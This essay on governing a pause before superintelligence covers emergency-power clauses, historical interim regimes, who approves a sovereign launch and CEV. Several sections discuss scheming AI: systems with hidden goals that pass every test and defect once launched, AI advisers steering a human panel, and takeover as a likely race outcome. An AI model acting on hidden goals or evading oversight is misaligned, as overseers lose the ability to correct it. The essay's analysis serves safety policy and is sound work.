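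Plan A would involve nearly all of this on a vast scale. Its researchers would misalign some AIs on purpose, and if those AIs can want anything, the researchers will have made sure they never get it. From 2035 to 2040, the billion fast AIs that Kokotajlo imagines would live through 500 billion subjective years, about 12 times as many years as all of humanity would live through in the same period. Someone who sees only a 1% chance that these years matter as much as human ones should still give them the weight of 5 billion human years.

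Developers could try to build AIs that are content with bounded work. Success would resolve much of the conflict, but a model's reports that it is content are weak evidence, because a company can train it to say so. Studying what happens inside models is more promising, because it could help people detect hidden goals and signs of distress.

People could also bargain with AIs, as Plan A proposes to do if any of them make progress towards escaping. *Plan A by AI 2040* asks why anyone should expect AIs of 2035 to keep their word, and whether they have enough continuity for their promises to mean anything. The AIs would have similar reasons to doubt a promise of more freedom after 2040, since the officials who made it might have left office by then.

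Some of the treatment of AI models is reversible. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could run a retired model again. But nobody can undo the years a model spent under constraint. A lower limit on capability would reduce this problem, since simpler systems are probably less likely to have interests, but it would also slow medical progress.

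### Commitments that could decide the second stage

| Commitment | Can people undo it? | Possible effect on the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Yes, within months, though agencies and records may survive | Officials whose jobs depend on the pause argue for keeping it |
| Research bans | Slowly, because people have to relearn the skills | Few people can judge a sovereign's design |
| Growing stocks of chips | Only by destroying data centres that the economy needs | If the deal collapses, someone launches in a rush |
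| Power to instruct bounded AI | Yes, until somebody uses it to seize control | One person or group chooses the sovereign's goal, or forbids a sovereign |
| Economic dependence | Easily at first, but perhaps not after a generation | AI already runs most of what a sovereign would take over |
| Deaths during the wait | No | Patients and their families press for an early launch |
| Constraint of AI systems | Only their future treatment | People grant AIs lasting freedoms before deciding on a sovereign, or owners resist any change |

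The deaths during the waiting period are the least reversible commitment, but the survivors can still launch a sovereign, keep waiting or give up the idea. Commitments that change who makes this choice are the most likely to settle it in advance. A successful coup does this at once, while economic dependence does it so gradually that there may be no clear moment for people to object.

Even a fair dividend could bias the decision. Plan A caps robots and computing power, and permit sales help pay for the dividend. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a price of around $200,000 per permit. If the government sold every permit at that price, it would receive $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American. Lifting the cap to make way for a sovereign would make the permits worthless, so voters would have a financial reason to keep the cap, whatever the state of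 alignment research. A dividend paid from a broad public fund would give them a smaller financial stake in the decision.

Rights for AI systems could bias the decision in the other direction. If AIs could vote, a company could gain a million votes by running a million more copies before an election. Protection from cruelty or deletion wouldn't give AIs political power in this way, so governments could grant it during the stable period without deciding whether to build a sovereign.

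Governments could measure dependence on AI by having a different city each year run its hospitals, power supply and food deliveries without it for as long as is safe. If cities of similar size managed three weeks in 2035 but only four days in 2039, people would be losing the ability to refuse demands from AI systems or their operators.

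## Writing interim rules: emergency powers and provisional governments

A stable period gives some people unusual powers, possibly for decades. Inspectors may enter private buildings, governments may seize chips, and a few officials may instruct the most capable AI that the ceiling allows. These powers can be designated temporary in a treaty. Many past governments also promised that their powers would be temporary, and what they did next is some evidence of which such promises are kept.

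### Restoring an order or founding a new one

In *Dictatorship* (1921), the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt distinguished between commissioned and sovereign dictators (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*). A commissioned dictator receives power from somebody else, for a limited time, to defend the existing constitution. A sovereign dictator sets that constitution aside and creates a new one in the name of the people, as the revolutionary governments in France did. No formal procedure can authorise a sovereign dictator, because the old rules no longer apply and the new ones don't exist yet. Schmitt later supported the Nazis and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, but the distinction is useful to people who reject his politics.

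Task-limited AI resembles the commissioned dictator because its authority comes from people, covers one job and ends when that job ends. A sovereign superintelligence resembles the sovereign dictator, especially under CEV, where it would act in humanity's name and no vote held today could confirm that it had extrapolated people's wishes correctly.

The comparison fails in several ways. A commissioned dictator restores the previous order, but a two-stage plan can't, because the previous order let anyone with enough chips build dangerous AI. The first stage creates new agencies, new criminal offences and a new balance of power between states, so an AI that follows its instructions perfectly may still be helping to found a new political order.

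Human dictators also depend on other people. Even Schmitt's sovereign needs the support of a large and powerful group to suspend the law, while a ruler with an AI workforce might not. Some Roman dictators faced prosecution after they left office. An AI's operators have later careers to worry about, but the AI itself has none. Schmitt's sovereign dictator rules only until the new constitution takes effect, whereas a sovereign superintelligence might never hand over power.

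Someone drafting interim rules for AI can settle how long an emergency order lasts and who reviews it without predicting the emergency. Schmitt would have considered it futile to write detailed rules for an interim regime. He argued that nobody can foresee an emergency or the means needed to end it, so the law can at most determine who decides. He is partly right about AI, since someone drafting a treaty in 2027 can't list the methods a covert project will use in 2035.

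There is also some evidence that written limits restrain governments. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that countries without constitutional emergency rules are significantly more likely to declare an emergency than countries with them. Among countries with such rules, governments declare emergencies more often where the rules make it easy.

### How four temporary arrangements ended

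Rome appointed dictators at least 85 times in three centuries, according to *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, the University of Michigan Press's introduction to a book by the historian Mark Wilson. Normally the Senate asked for a dictator and a consul named one. The dictator received a specific task, such as fighting a war, putting down a revolt or holding an election. In Wilson's account, as described in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2022), a dictator outranked every other official, but only within his mandate.

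Ancient writers also mention a six-month limit on dictatorships, though historians disagree about how strict it was. If it was loose, finishing the task probably did more than the time limit to end a dictatorship, since a dictator appointed to hold an election had nothing left to do once it was over.

The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war, under a law that approved what he had already done, including the killing of his enemies, and gave him power to reorganise the state with no end date. In Schmitt's terms, Sulla held a sovereign dictatorship under the name of a commissioned one. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar later held the office for longer and longer terms. His first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days. He later received a term of a year, then one of ten years, and in early 44 BC he became dictator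 for life, a few weeks before his assassination. Both men had armies loyal to them personally, so the Senate had no way to hold them to a mandate.

Russia's Provisional Government of 1917 had nearly the opposite problem. It took office in March, after the tsar abdicated, and saw itself as a caretaker. It left land reform, the form of the state and the demands of national minorities largely to a Constituent Assembly that all adults would elect. This was a principled position, because nobody had elected the government. But preparing the election took months, and the government postponed the vote from September to November while it continued an unpopular war. Peasants seized land without waiting. Many soldiers obeyed the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, more readily than they obeyed ministers.

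The Bolsheviks overthrew Russia's Provisional Government on 7 November 1917, and voting for the Constituent Assembly began 18 days later. They won only about a quarter of the vote, so they shut the Assembly down after a single session in January 1918. An earlier election might not have saved the government, because the war was damaging it so badly. Still, a caretaker that postpones all the large questions lets whoever is willing to act first decide them.

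South Africa's negotiators postponed the decision on a final constitution but limited the options in advance. In 1993 the country had no legislature elected by all its people, and the outgoing white government would not accept a new majority with unlimited freedom to write the constitution. The negotiators therefore agreed on an interim constitution with 34 principles that any final text had to satisfy. An elected assembly then had two years to write that text and needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. If the assembly had deadlocked, the procedure could have led to a referendum and eventually to a new election, in which its members might have lost their seats.

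The assembly adopted a text in May 1996, but in September the new Constitutional Court refused to certify it. Among other faults, the text gave the provinces too little power and didn't protect the bill of rights well enough against later amendment. The court explained its refusal, so the assembly knew what to fix. It passed a corrected version about five weeks later, and the court certified it in December. The arrangement had a democratic defect, since negotiators who had not been elected for the purpose set limits on an elected assembly. It worked partly because the largest party, the African National Congress, accepted the court's ruling.

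In West Germany, a provisional arrangement lasted because it worked well. When the Western occupying powers asked for a constitution in 1948, German state leaders feared that writing one would make the division of the country permanent. The drafters therefore called their text a Basic Law, and state parliaments, rather than voters, approved it. It took effect in May 1949. Its last article provided that it would lapse once the German people freely adopted a constitution. Reunification in 1990 was an obvious occasion to adopt one, but East Germany joined the existing state by a quicker route in the Basic Law, which is still in force.

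This turned out well mainly because the provisional rules were good. The drafters barred amendments to the protection of human dignity, and parliaments have since changed other parts of the text more than 60 times. People who write interim rules for AI should therefore ask whether they would accept them permanently. The German case also shows that a condition for ending an arrangement has little effect unless someone has to act on it by a set date.

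### Emergencies and democratic decline

Four cases can illustrate mechanisms, but they can't show how often temporary powers do harm. Emergencies are common enough to study statistically. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 by combining experts' ratings of each country's democracy with records of declared emergencies. Their Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), reports that the ratings contain 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After they adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. When a serious decline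 coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases. The second edition of the study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the 59% estimate to 75%.

These percentages are relative. If a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to decline in any year, a 75% increase makes it 3.5%. Over ten years, that would raise the chance of a decline from about 18% to 30%. The 2% baseline is illustrative, and most emergencies are far shorter than the stable period of a two-stage plan.

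The change from 59% to 75%, for the same number of countries and the same years, suggests that the result is sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy, and a leader who already wants more power will look for a reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this in their 2019 abstract, where they compare an emergency to a fever that may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse.

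Turkey seems to fit both descriptions. The attempted coup of 2016 was a real crisis, but President Erdogan's government used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

*The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) provides a partial test of whether emergency powers alone harm democracy. In consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared after domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but emergencies declared after natural disasters were not. If the legal powers alone did the damage, both kinds should be harmful, so the cause of the emergency or the motives of whoever declares it must also matter. An AI emergency would be man-made and would involve a struggle over power, which puts it in the group associated with decline.

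*Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of natural disasters in 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, examines whether emergency powers achieve their official purpose. It scores constitutions by whether they let the government dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media in an emergency. For disasters that affect similar numbers of people, the main estimate implies that a country with the maximum score has about 2.2 times as many deaths as one with the minimum. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of this difference.

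They interpret the link as causal, partly because countries that suffer more from disasters don't have more permissive constitutions. But they found no significant difference between disasters in which the government declared an emergency and those in which it didn't. If the powers themselves caused the deaths, most of the harm should occur when governments use them. Permissive constitutions may instead be more common in countries whose governments handle disasters badly for other reasons.

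*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) has the same problem. It found that, across 79 countries, governments become more repressive during an emergency and further terrorist attacks become more likely. Governments presumably declare emergencies when they expect more attacks, so the second finding is only weak evidence that emergencies are counterproductive.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison because nearly every government faced the same threat at the same time. Ninety-nine of them had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the powers a government stood to gain explained these decisions better than the severity of the outbreak did.

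Governments also break emergency rules fairly often. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. Autocracies broke the rules more often. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, report that democracies were substantially more likely to declare unlawful emergencies during the pandemic, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. So even a treaty among well-governed democracies would need precise rules, because they too may break rules when frightened.

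### Rising majorities for renewal

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism by the Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposed making emergencies progressively harder to extend. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature would then have to approve the emergency, and each renewal would need a larger majority. South Africa's final constitution contains a less elaborate version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for every later one.

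The table applies Ackerman's percentages to a treaty council of 25 governments with one vote each.

| Period of emergency | Share required | Votes required |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | Simple majority | 13 |
| Next two months | 60% | 15 |
| Next two months | 70% | 18 |
| Any later period | 80% | 20 |

After six months, any six governments could end the emergency. This rule guards against the same narrow majority repeatedly renewing powers that it enjoys using. If the danger is real, most sceptics should be able to see it after six months.

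Ackerman's rule depends on it being safe to return to normal. When an anti-terrorism emergency lapses, the police go back to needing warrants. If a capability ceiling lapsed in the same way, six governments could restart the race to superintelligence. The requirement for rising majorities should therefore apply only to exceptional powers, such as searching homes without a warrant or using AI to break into a suspected covert project's computers. The ceiling and ordinary inspections should continue when those powers lapse.

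But if a ceiling stays until 80% of governments vote to lift it, a small minority can block any change, which is the problem Hanson sees in the long reflection. South Africa's deadlock procedure suggests a compromise. The interim constitution would have stayed in force through a deadlock, but the assembly's members risked losing their seats. A treaty could keep the ceiling for a while after a missed deadline but dismiss the council that missed it.

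### Other clauses for an interim AI regime

The draft clauses below are in italics, each followed by the failure it is meant to prevent.

1. *The council that declares an emergency may not direct the response, and the agency that responds may not declare or extend an emergency.* Without this separation, officials can prolong their own powers. In 2020, for example, Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament couldn't meet. As a result, parliament did not confirm the state of emergency, although the constitution required it to. An AI council should be able to meet remotely, and an order should lapse if the council hasn't voted within, say, 72 hours. The separation should apply to AI systems too. If one model both reports a covert project and shuts it down, a single fault can produce a false alarm and an attack on innocent people. Adding more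 approving bodies may not help, since Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them.

2. *Every emergency order expires after 60 days unless the council renews it, and so do the access rights of any AI that acts under it.* *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions set out in detail who can declare an emergency and how, but not how it ends. France declared an emergency for 12 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then kept extending it for nearly two years. Engineers can make an AI's passwords and chip permissions stop working on a fixed date, which is more than any Roman could do to a legion. A fresh order based on the same facts should count as a renewal, so that the council can't reset the required majority to 13 votes.

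3. *Each order must name its task and the result that completes it.* This prevents open-ended orders like Krueger's, which covered "the foreseeable future". "Find the 4,000 missing chips and move them to a monitored site" has a result that outsiders can check. The treaty should also list only a few grounds for declaring an emergency, because Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies in countries whose constitutions allow more grounds.

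4. *The tests for ending the interim regime take effect with the treaty, and the council may not change them alone.* Officials who write the tests later can adjust them to stay in power or to leave early. South Africa's parties agreed on their 34 principles before the first election, when none of them knew exactly how much power it would have. Governments would similarly find it easier to agree on a standard for alignment research before they know whose researchers are closest to meeting it. Each test needs a review date and a body that has to hold the review, or it may end up like the last article of the Basic Law.

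5. *A named court stays open throughout any emergency, may suspend any order, and must give reasons when it rejects one.* Otherwise the council would judge whether its own actions were legal. Some countries closed their courts during the pandemic, and in Bangladesh and Nigeria this meant that people could no longer challenge government policies. Governments should appoint the judges before the first emergency and give them technical staff of their own, since a court that relies on the enforcement agency's AI to explain the evidence isn't independent of that agency. Peltz's results support this clause, because abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court. Abuse was also less likely where opposition parties could investigate the government. Ackerman would go further and give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency.

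6. *These limits apply to every use of the listed powers, whatever a government calls it.* Strict rules for declared emergencies can encourage governments to avoid declaring them. During the pandemic, Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead, and India imposed a nationwide lockdown without involving parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a broader pattern in India under Narendra Modi, in which numerous presidential orders added up to undeclared rule by decree. A government that wanted to raid a laboratory could similarly call the raid a tax inspection.

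7. *The council must settle a list of urgent questions within one year, in ways that later councils can reverse, and may not settle a separate list of reserved questions.* Russia's Provisional Government shows the danger of leaving too much for later. Urgent questions for an AI regime would include who receives the income from automated work and how companies may treat AI systems that might have interests. The reserved list should include any handover to AI and the launch of a sovereign, which need a different decision-making body. The Provisional Government did not keep to its own reserved list. In September 1917 it declared Russia a republic, although the Assembly was supposed to choose the form of the state.

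None of these clauses would have stopped Sulla, because his soldiers obeyed him and not the law. An interim regime, unlike Rome, could train its enforcement AIs to refuse orders that have expired or that the court has suspended. Whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, so the agency that uses these systems should not have the power to retrain them.

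## Deciding to move on: who decides and by what test

If an interim council may not launch a sovereign or hand authority to AI, someone else has to make those decisions. The rules must specify who may propose a launch, what evidence is required, who approves the launch, and who can still stop it.

The right to propose a launch needs limits because people can reverse a rejection but not a launch. Suppose a badly flawed proposal has a 10% chance of passing each time it comes to a vote. If its supporters bring it back every year, it has about a 65% chance of passing within ten years. A treaty could allow one proposal every five years and require the proposer to show what has changed since the last one.

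### Conditions for ending a halt

In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence (full text in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until a wide consensus of scientists expects developers to do it "safely and controllably", and until the public firmly backs the idea. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

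The Statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The other 62% were more optimistic, but few people would call 62% a consensus. A usable rule needs a numerical threshold, such as 90% of a named panel putting the risk below 1%.

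Public buy-in also needs a numerical threshold. A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll shows support for a halt, but it doesn't measure how many people would back a launch once they had that proof.

The word "controllably" causes a bigger problem for a two-stage plan. A sovereign doesn't accept further direction, so a strict reading of the Statement would rule one out. The conditions in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* have the same effect, because they require proof that people can control such systems, as well as wide agreement to build them. A superintelligence that people can always correct might pass both tests. Anyone who wants to launch a sovereign would need a different standard, under which the system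 must be reliable enough that people no longer need to control it.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting their limits, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
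- A cautious development project exists, and the whole world can monitor it.

They add that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. The track record is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers would build it with systems too weak to take over, and the most important failures might appear only in stronger ones.

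### A deadlock that lets capability rise

Under Article III of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council decides by consensus whether to change the agreement's limits. The US and China are the council's only initial members, and a proposed change fails if they disagree. A technical body can propose new thresholds, but either country can veto them. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

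Under these rules, one veto is enough to block either a higher or a lower limit. If the council deadlocks, the limit on computing operations stays the same, which permits more capable AI every year that algorithms improve. An automatic yearly reduction, which the council could cancel only by consensus, would make deadlock safer.

The 30-day power should also be restricted to lowering limits. As drafted, it covers any urgent change, so an official who feared a covert project could use it to raise the limit. A company might then finish a dangerous training run before the 30 days were over.

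Raising the limits wouldn't be enough to permit a sovereign. Article I forbids superintelligence outright, and the draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. A benevolent sovereign would have that ability too, so the parties would have to change the treaty's central promise. Scher and colleagues also warn that leaders might weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They could then skip every test, so independent inspectors should have to confirm that the covert project exists before leaders act.

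### Plan A's handover

Under Plan A, people would give AIs lasting authority before anyone builds superintelligence. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, this happens once people are very certain that their expert-level AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Governments then give these AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, the final say over anything that could wreck the world, such as nuclear weapons or a breach of the US-China deal. Human leaders keep the "policy layer", which covers everyday decisions. If somebody attempts a coup and orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

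The argument for this is that once AIs are trustworthy, the remaining danger comes mostly from people. For example, a president can't bind the next one to keep a deal. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) similarly argues that the US and China might be able to trust suitably trained AIs to keep an agreement when they can't trust each other.

This is arguably not the second stage, because the AIs in Plan A are no smarter than top human experts and their authority is mostly a power to refuse. Alexander adds that the standard of proof for superintelligence is higher, so the AIs would not rush to build it.

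But the handover would probably settle the second stage. Alexander thinks that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence is safe, people should give them until then. In the story, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, though he attributes that timing to narrative flow. In either case, the date depends largely on the AIs' judgement. A later government that wanted to keep the ceiling forever might have to leave the deal, and the AIs would have the final say over that too. His account includes no procedure for taking authority back from them. The people who approve the handover may therefore be making the last human decision about a sovereign, so they should apply the tests for launching one.

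Kokotajlo separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI could do them great harm if it chose to, and they hand over decisions when the AI in practice chooses what happens. Under Plan A's handover, people hand over nearly all trust but only some decisions. The remaining decisions could pass to the AI without another vote. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's thinking is a better guide to the kingdom's next war.

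A critic in the comments finds the idea of handing over trust unclear, because a country's workers could also seize everything from its shareholders if they all cooperated, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed trust to the workers. This is a good objection when AI spreads gradually through an economy, but it matters less for missiles, because someone has to sign an order on a particular day.

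The evidence for such an order would be hard to assess. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a standard called the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI meets it if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure its successors are better in all three respects. Small flaws would then shrink with each generation. But people would have to judge the AI's wisdom on the questions where its work is hardest for them to check. The roadmap was written for a company only 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, and it describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely result in that situation. One of Plan A's main advantages is that it would give people years to apply the standard.

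In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a Plan A author wrote that he thinks people should mostly be handing philosophical problems to the AIs by this point. He added that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and that he wishes the team had considered this more carefully.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests that a handover might not be permanent. It gives several reasons why AIs might return power, such as having finished a limited job or realising that they couldn't stay trustworthy if they became more capable. The post therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place. A commenter on another copy of the post replies that institutions can formally survive while people lose the skill to run them, because reviewing an AI's plans doesn't teach anyone to make their own. In any case, if power returns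 only when the AI agrees, people can't take it back themselves.

A narrower handover could achieve much of the same result. The AI could have the power to refuse a launch order but not to fire a missile, and the two governments could remove it if they acted together. One leader planning a coup couldn't get around it. If the AI were faulty, it might leave a country undefended for a while, but people could replace it. This version would belong to the first stage, as long as tests showed that the joint removal procedure still worked.

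### Who should approve a launch

Developers know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from launching them. If any of five companies could launch alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe, the chance of at least one bad launch would be about 41%. Companies may also need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

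A government project would have better security but not necessarily better motives. The same paper quotes a US congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to" AGI. Officials whose job is to win that race are poorly placed to decide that nobody should build AGI. Joint approval by the US and China would reduce this problem, but it would leave out the people who live elsewhere, about four-fifths of the world's population. The two governments might also trade approval for concessions on something unrelated, such as tariffs.

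A world vote would have the strongest claim to legitimacy if it were free everywhere, but today it wouldn't be. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery and spend months hearing evidence, is more practical. If 1,000 members were allocated in proportion to population, India and China would have about 175 each and the US about 42. The US government might refuse to be bound by such a body, but it might accept one that only sets the highest tolerable risk.

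An article in Forethought's newsletter argues for giving major moral decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they are more likely than people to get the answers right and less likely to make a horrendous mistake. The author responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That reply is strongest when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, and weaker in a stable period when people still have working institutions and time to use them.

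People can also rely on AIs for some tasks and not others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum between treating an AI as a likely schemer and trusting it with everything. For example, AIs could look for flaws in a proposed design while humans decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But if a human panel always follows its AI advisers, the AIs are making the decision, whatever the panel's rules are. Auditors could test for this by slipping a few bad recommendations into the panel's papers and counting how many it approves.

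| Candidate | Competence | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High on their own systems, lower on security and politics | Very low | Severe, since a launch could make them rich and powerful | Low, because one company can act alone |
| US and China | High if they employ good scientists | Low outside the two countries | Severe, since each may want a sovereign that favours it | High, since each has a veto |
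| International body | Depends on its staff | Moderate | Moderate, since members may trade votes | Moderate with a supermajority, very high if every member has a veto |
| World vote | Low on technical questions | High if the vote is free | Low overall, though sick and old people gain more from an early launch | Low |
| Citizens' assembly | Moderate after months of study | Moderate | Low, though bribing a small group is easier | Low with majority voting |
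| AI advisers | Possibly the highest, but hard to check | None of their own | Severe if a launch would free or replace them | Low, especially if their training was similar |

Every candidate has a serious weakness, so it seems best to divide the work. An assembly could set the maximum risk before anyone estimates it. Independent scientists could then make the estimate, and governments could vote on the launch. A court could check the proposal against existing tests and return it with reasons if it fails, as South Africa's Constitutional Court did with the country's draft constitution.

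### Three estimates and four rules

The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose three equally respected teams study a proposed sovereign and put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%. The table shows the decision under four rules and three limits on acceptable risk. The 9% limit comes from the timing model, assuming that the pause has a 1% chance of failing each year and that research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year.

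| Rule | Estimate that counts | Limit of 9% | Limit of 6% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one team can approve | 1% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Two of three teams must approve | 5% | Launch | Launch | Wait |
| The average must be within the limit | 8.7% | Launch | Wait | Wait |
| Every team must approve | 20% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

With a 6% limit, the teams' findings support a launch under majority voting but not under averaging. Majority voting ignores how worried the outvoted team is. If that team raised its estimate from 20% to 90%, the vote would still be two to one, but the average would rise to 32%.

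If each team is equally likely to be right, the average is the best estimate of the risk. An 8.7% chance of killing eight billion people means about 700 million expected deaths. But averaging rewards exaggeration. A team that believes the risk is 20% and wants to prevent the launch could report 100%, which would raise the average to about 35%. Organisers could discourage this by testing the teams beforehand on questions with known answers and giving less weight to teams that exaggerate. Requiring every team to approve protects best against a bad launch, but it lets one stubborn or corrupt team block a good launch forever.

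A large disagreement is also a reason to find out who is right. Suppose two more years of tests would settle it, and people would launch only if the true risk turned out to be 1% or 5%. If the pause had a 1% chance of failing each year, the total risk from waiting and then possibly launching would be about 4%, less than half the risk of launching immediately. In one case out of three, the tests would confirm the 20% estimate and people would have to keep waiting, which would add more risk.

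### Agreeing on CEV in advance

Even if a launch is safe enough, people have to agree on what the sovereign should do. Arbital suggests that they agree in advance to attempt CEV next.

Arbital compares people who disagree about what is good to two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither scientist would let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise. They could still agree on an AI that works out the mass from evidence, since each expects it to confirm their own figure. Similarly, people who disagree about what is good might agree on a procedure for finding out what they would want after learning more. Agreeing is easiest before anybody has seen the result, so governments should sign an agreement early and set up checks that hold later officials to it.

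They would still have to agree on whose wishes count. Arbital recommends counting every living person's wishes equally. A commenter points out that rich people could argue for weighting wishes by current influence, and parents of large families could argue for including future generations. Equal weight would also reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. Public support may be hard to win. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post would like more discussion of CEV but admits to having no one-paragraph explanation that an ordinary smart reader would accept as fair.

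The same Arbital entry describes a conflict between checking CEV's result and leaving it alone. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV system and looked at its plan before launch, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and changed it. If they had refused to look, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. Checking protects against errors but tempts people to replace humanity's considered wishes with their own.

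Arbital first suggests letting one person look and send back only a yes or no, much like the Last Judge in Yudkowsky's 2004 plan. To stop any other information from getting out, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. But repeated attempts would weaken this protection. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick one outcome from 1,024, so programmers who kept revising the system could gradually steer it.

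Repeated attempts also make the judge more likely to approve a plan with hidden errors. Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, 70% are visibly bad and 10% are bad in a way the judge can't see. With a single attempt, the chance of approving a disaster is 10%. If the programmers keep trying until the judge approves, the chance rises to one in three. An agreement on CEV should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, preferably at one or two, and require a new public decision after that.

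Arbital's other check covers the case where the system works but most people turn out to have terrible values, such as wanting to own artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors separately and give them a yes-or-no vote on the plan for everyone. If they voted no, the AI would recalculate the plan, leaving out any wishes that people would pursue without regard for others if they had the power. If they voted no again, the system would shut down.

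This check would do little against programming errors, because the same software would extrapolate both the plan and the vote on it. A human judge is better protection against those errors. The check would also give contributors a veto that other people lack. Under an international agreement, the contributors might mostly be American and Chinese, so other countries would have to decide whether they could accept this.

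### Who can still stop it

People can stop a sovereign only before its launch, or during a trial in which they still control its hardware. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation and every participating country should be able to halt dangerous AI development. This works well for research, which can restart after a false alarm, but it would make a final launch very difficult. If 25 countries each had an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72%.

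The number of countries needed to halt a project could therefore rise as the project passes its tests. Any one country might be able to stop the first training run, while stopping the last trial might take five. At launch, every country would lose its power to stop the system. A long trial would reveal many ordinary faults, but a system with hidden goals could behave well until then.

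## If the second stage never comes

If a system with hidden goals can behave well until its launch, people may never gather enough evidence to launch any sovereign. The second stage would then never happen, an outcome called *permanent deferral*. Even with good evidence, whoever is in charge might always prefer to wait another year. Or people could decide they don't want a sovereign at all.

The remedy depends on why the second stage never comes. More research might supply missing evidence, and better rules might stop officials from stalling. But if people have thought carefully and don't want a sovereign, there may be nothing to fix.

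### Can tests on a bounded system ever be enough?

The argument that they can't has four steps:

1. People can only test a system while they are still able to stop or correct it.
2. A system that shares their goals will behave well under those conditions. So will a capable system with other goals, because misbehaviour would lead people to correct it.
3. Good behaviour is therefore about equally likely in both cases, and says little about which kind of system they have.
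4. A launch removes the reason for the system with other goals to behave well.

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new system has hidden goals. If a system with hidden goals would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, the chance is still 20% after a thousand passes. But if it would fail 5% of tests and a safe system would never fail, 50 passes in a row reduce the chance to about 2%. So the argument is strongest against systems that would almost never fail a test, and a sovereign would probably be one of them.

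A bounded system has never had the chance to redesign an economy or settle another star system, so even if it is not deceptive, its record contains no evidence of what it would do with that chance.

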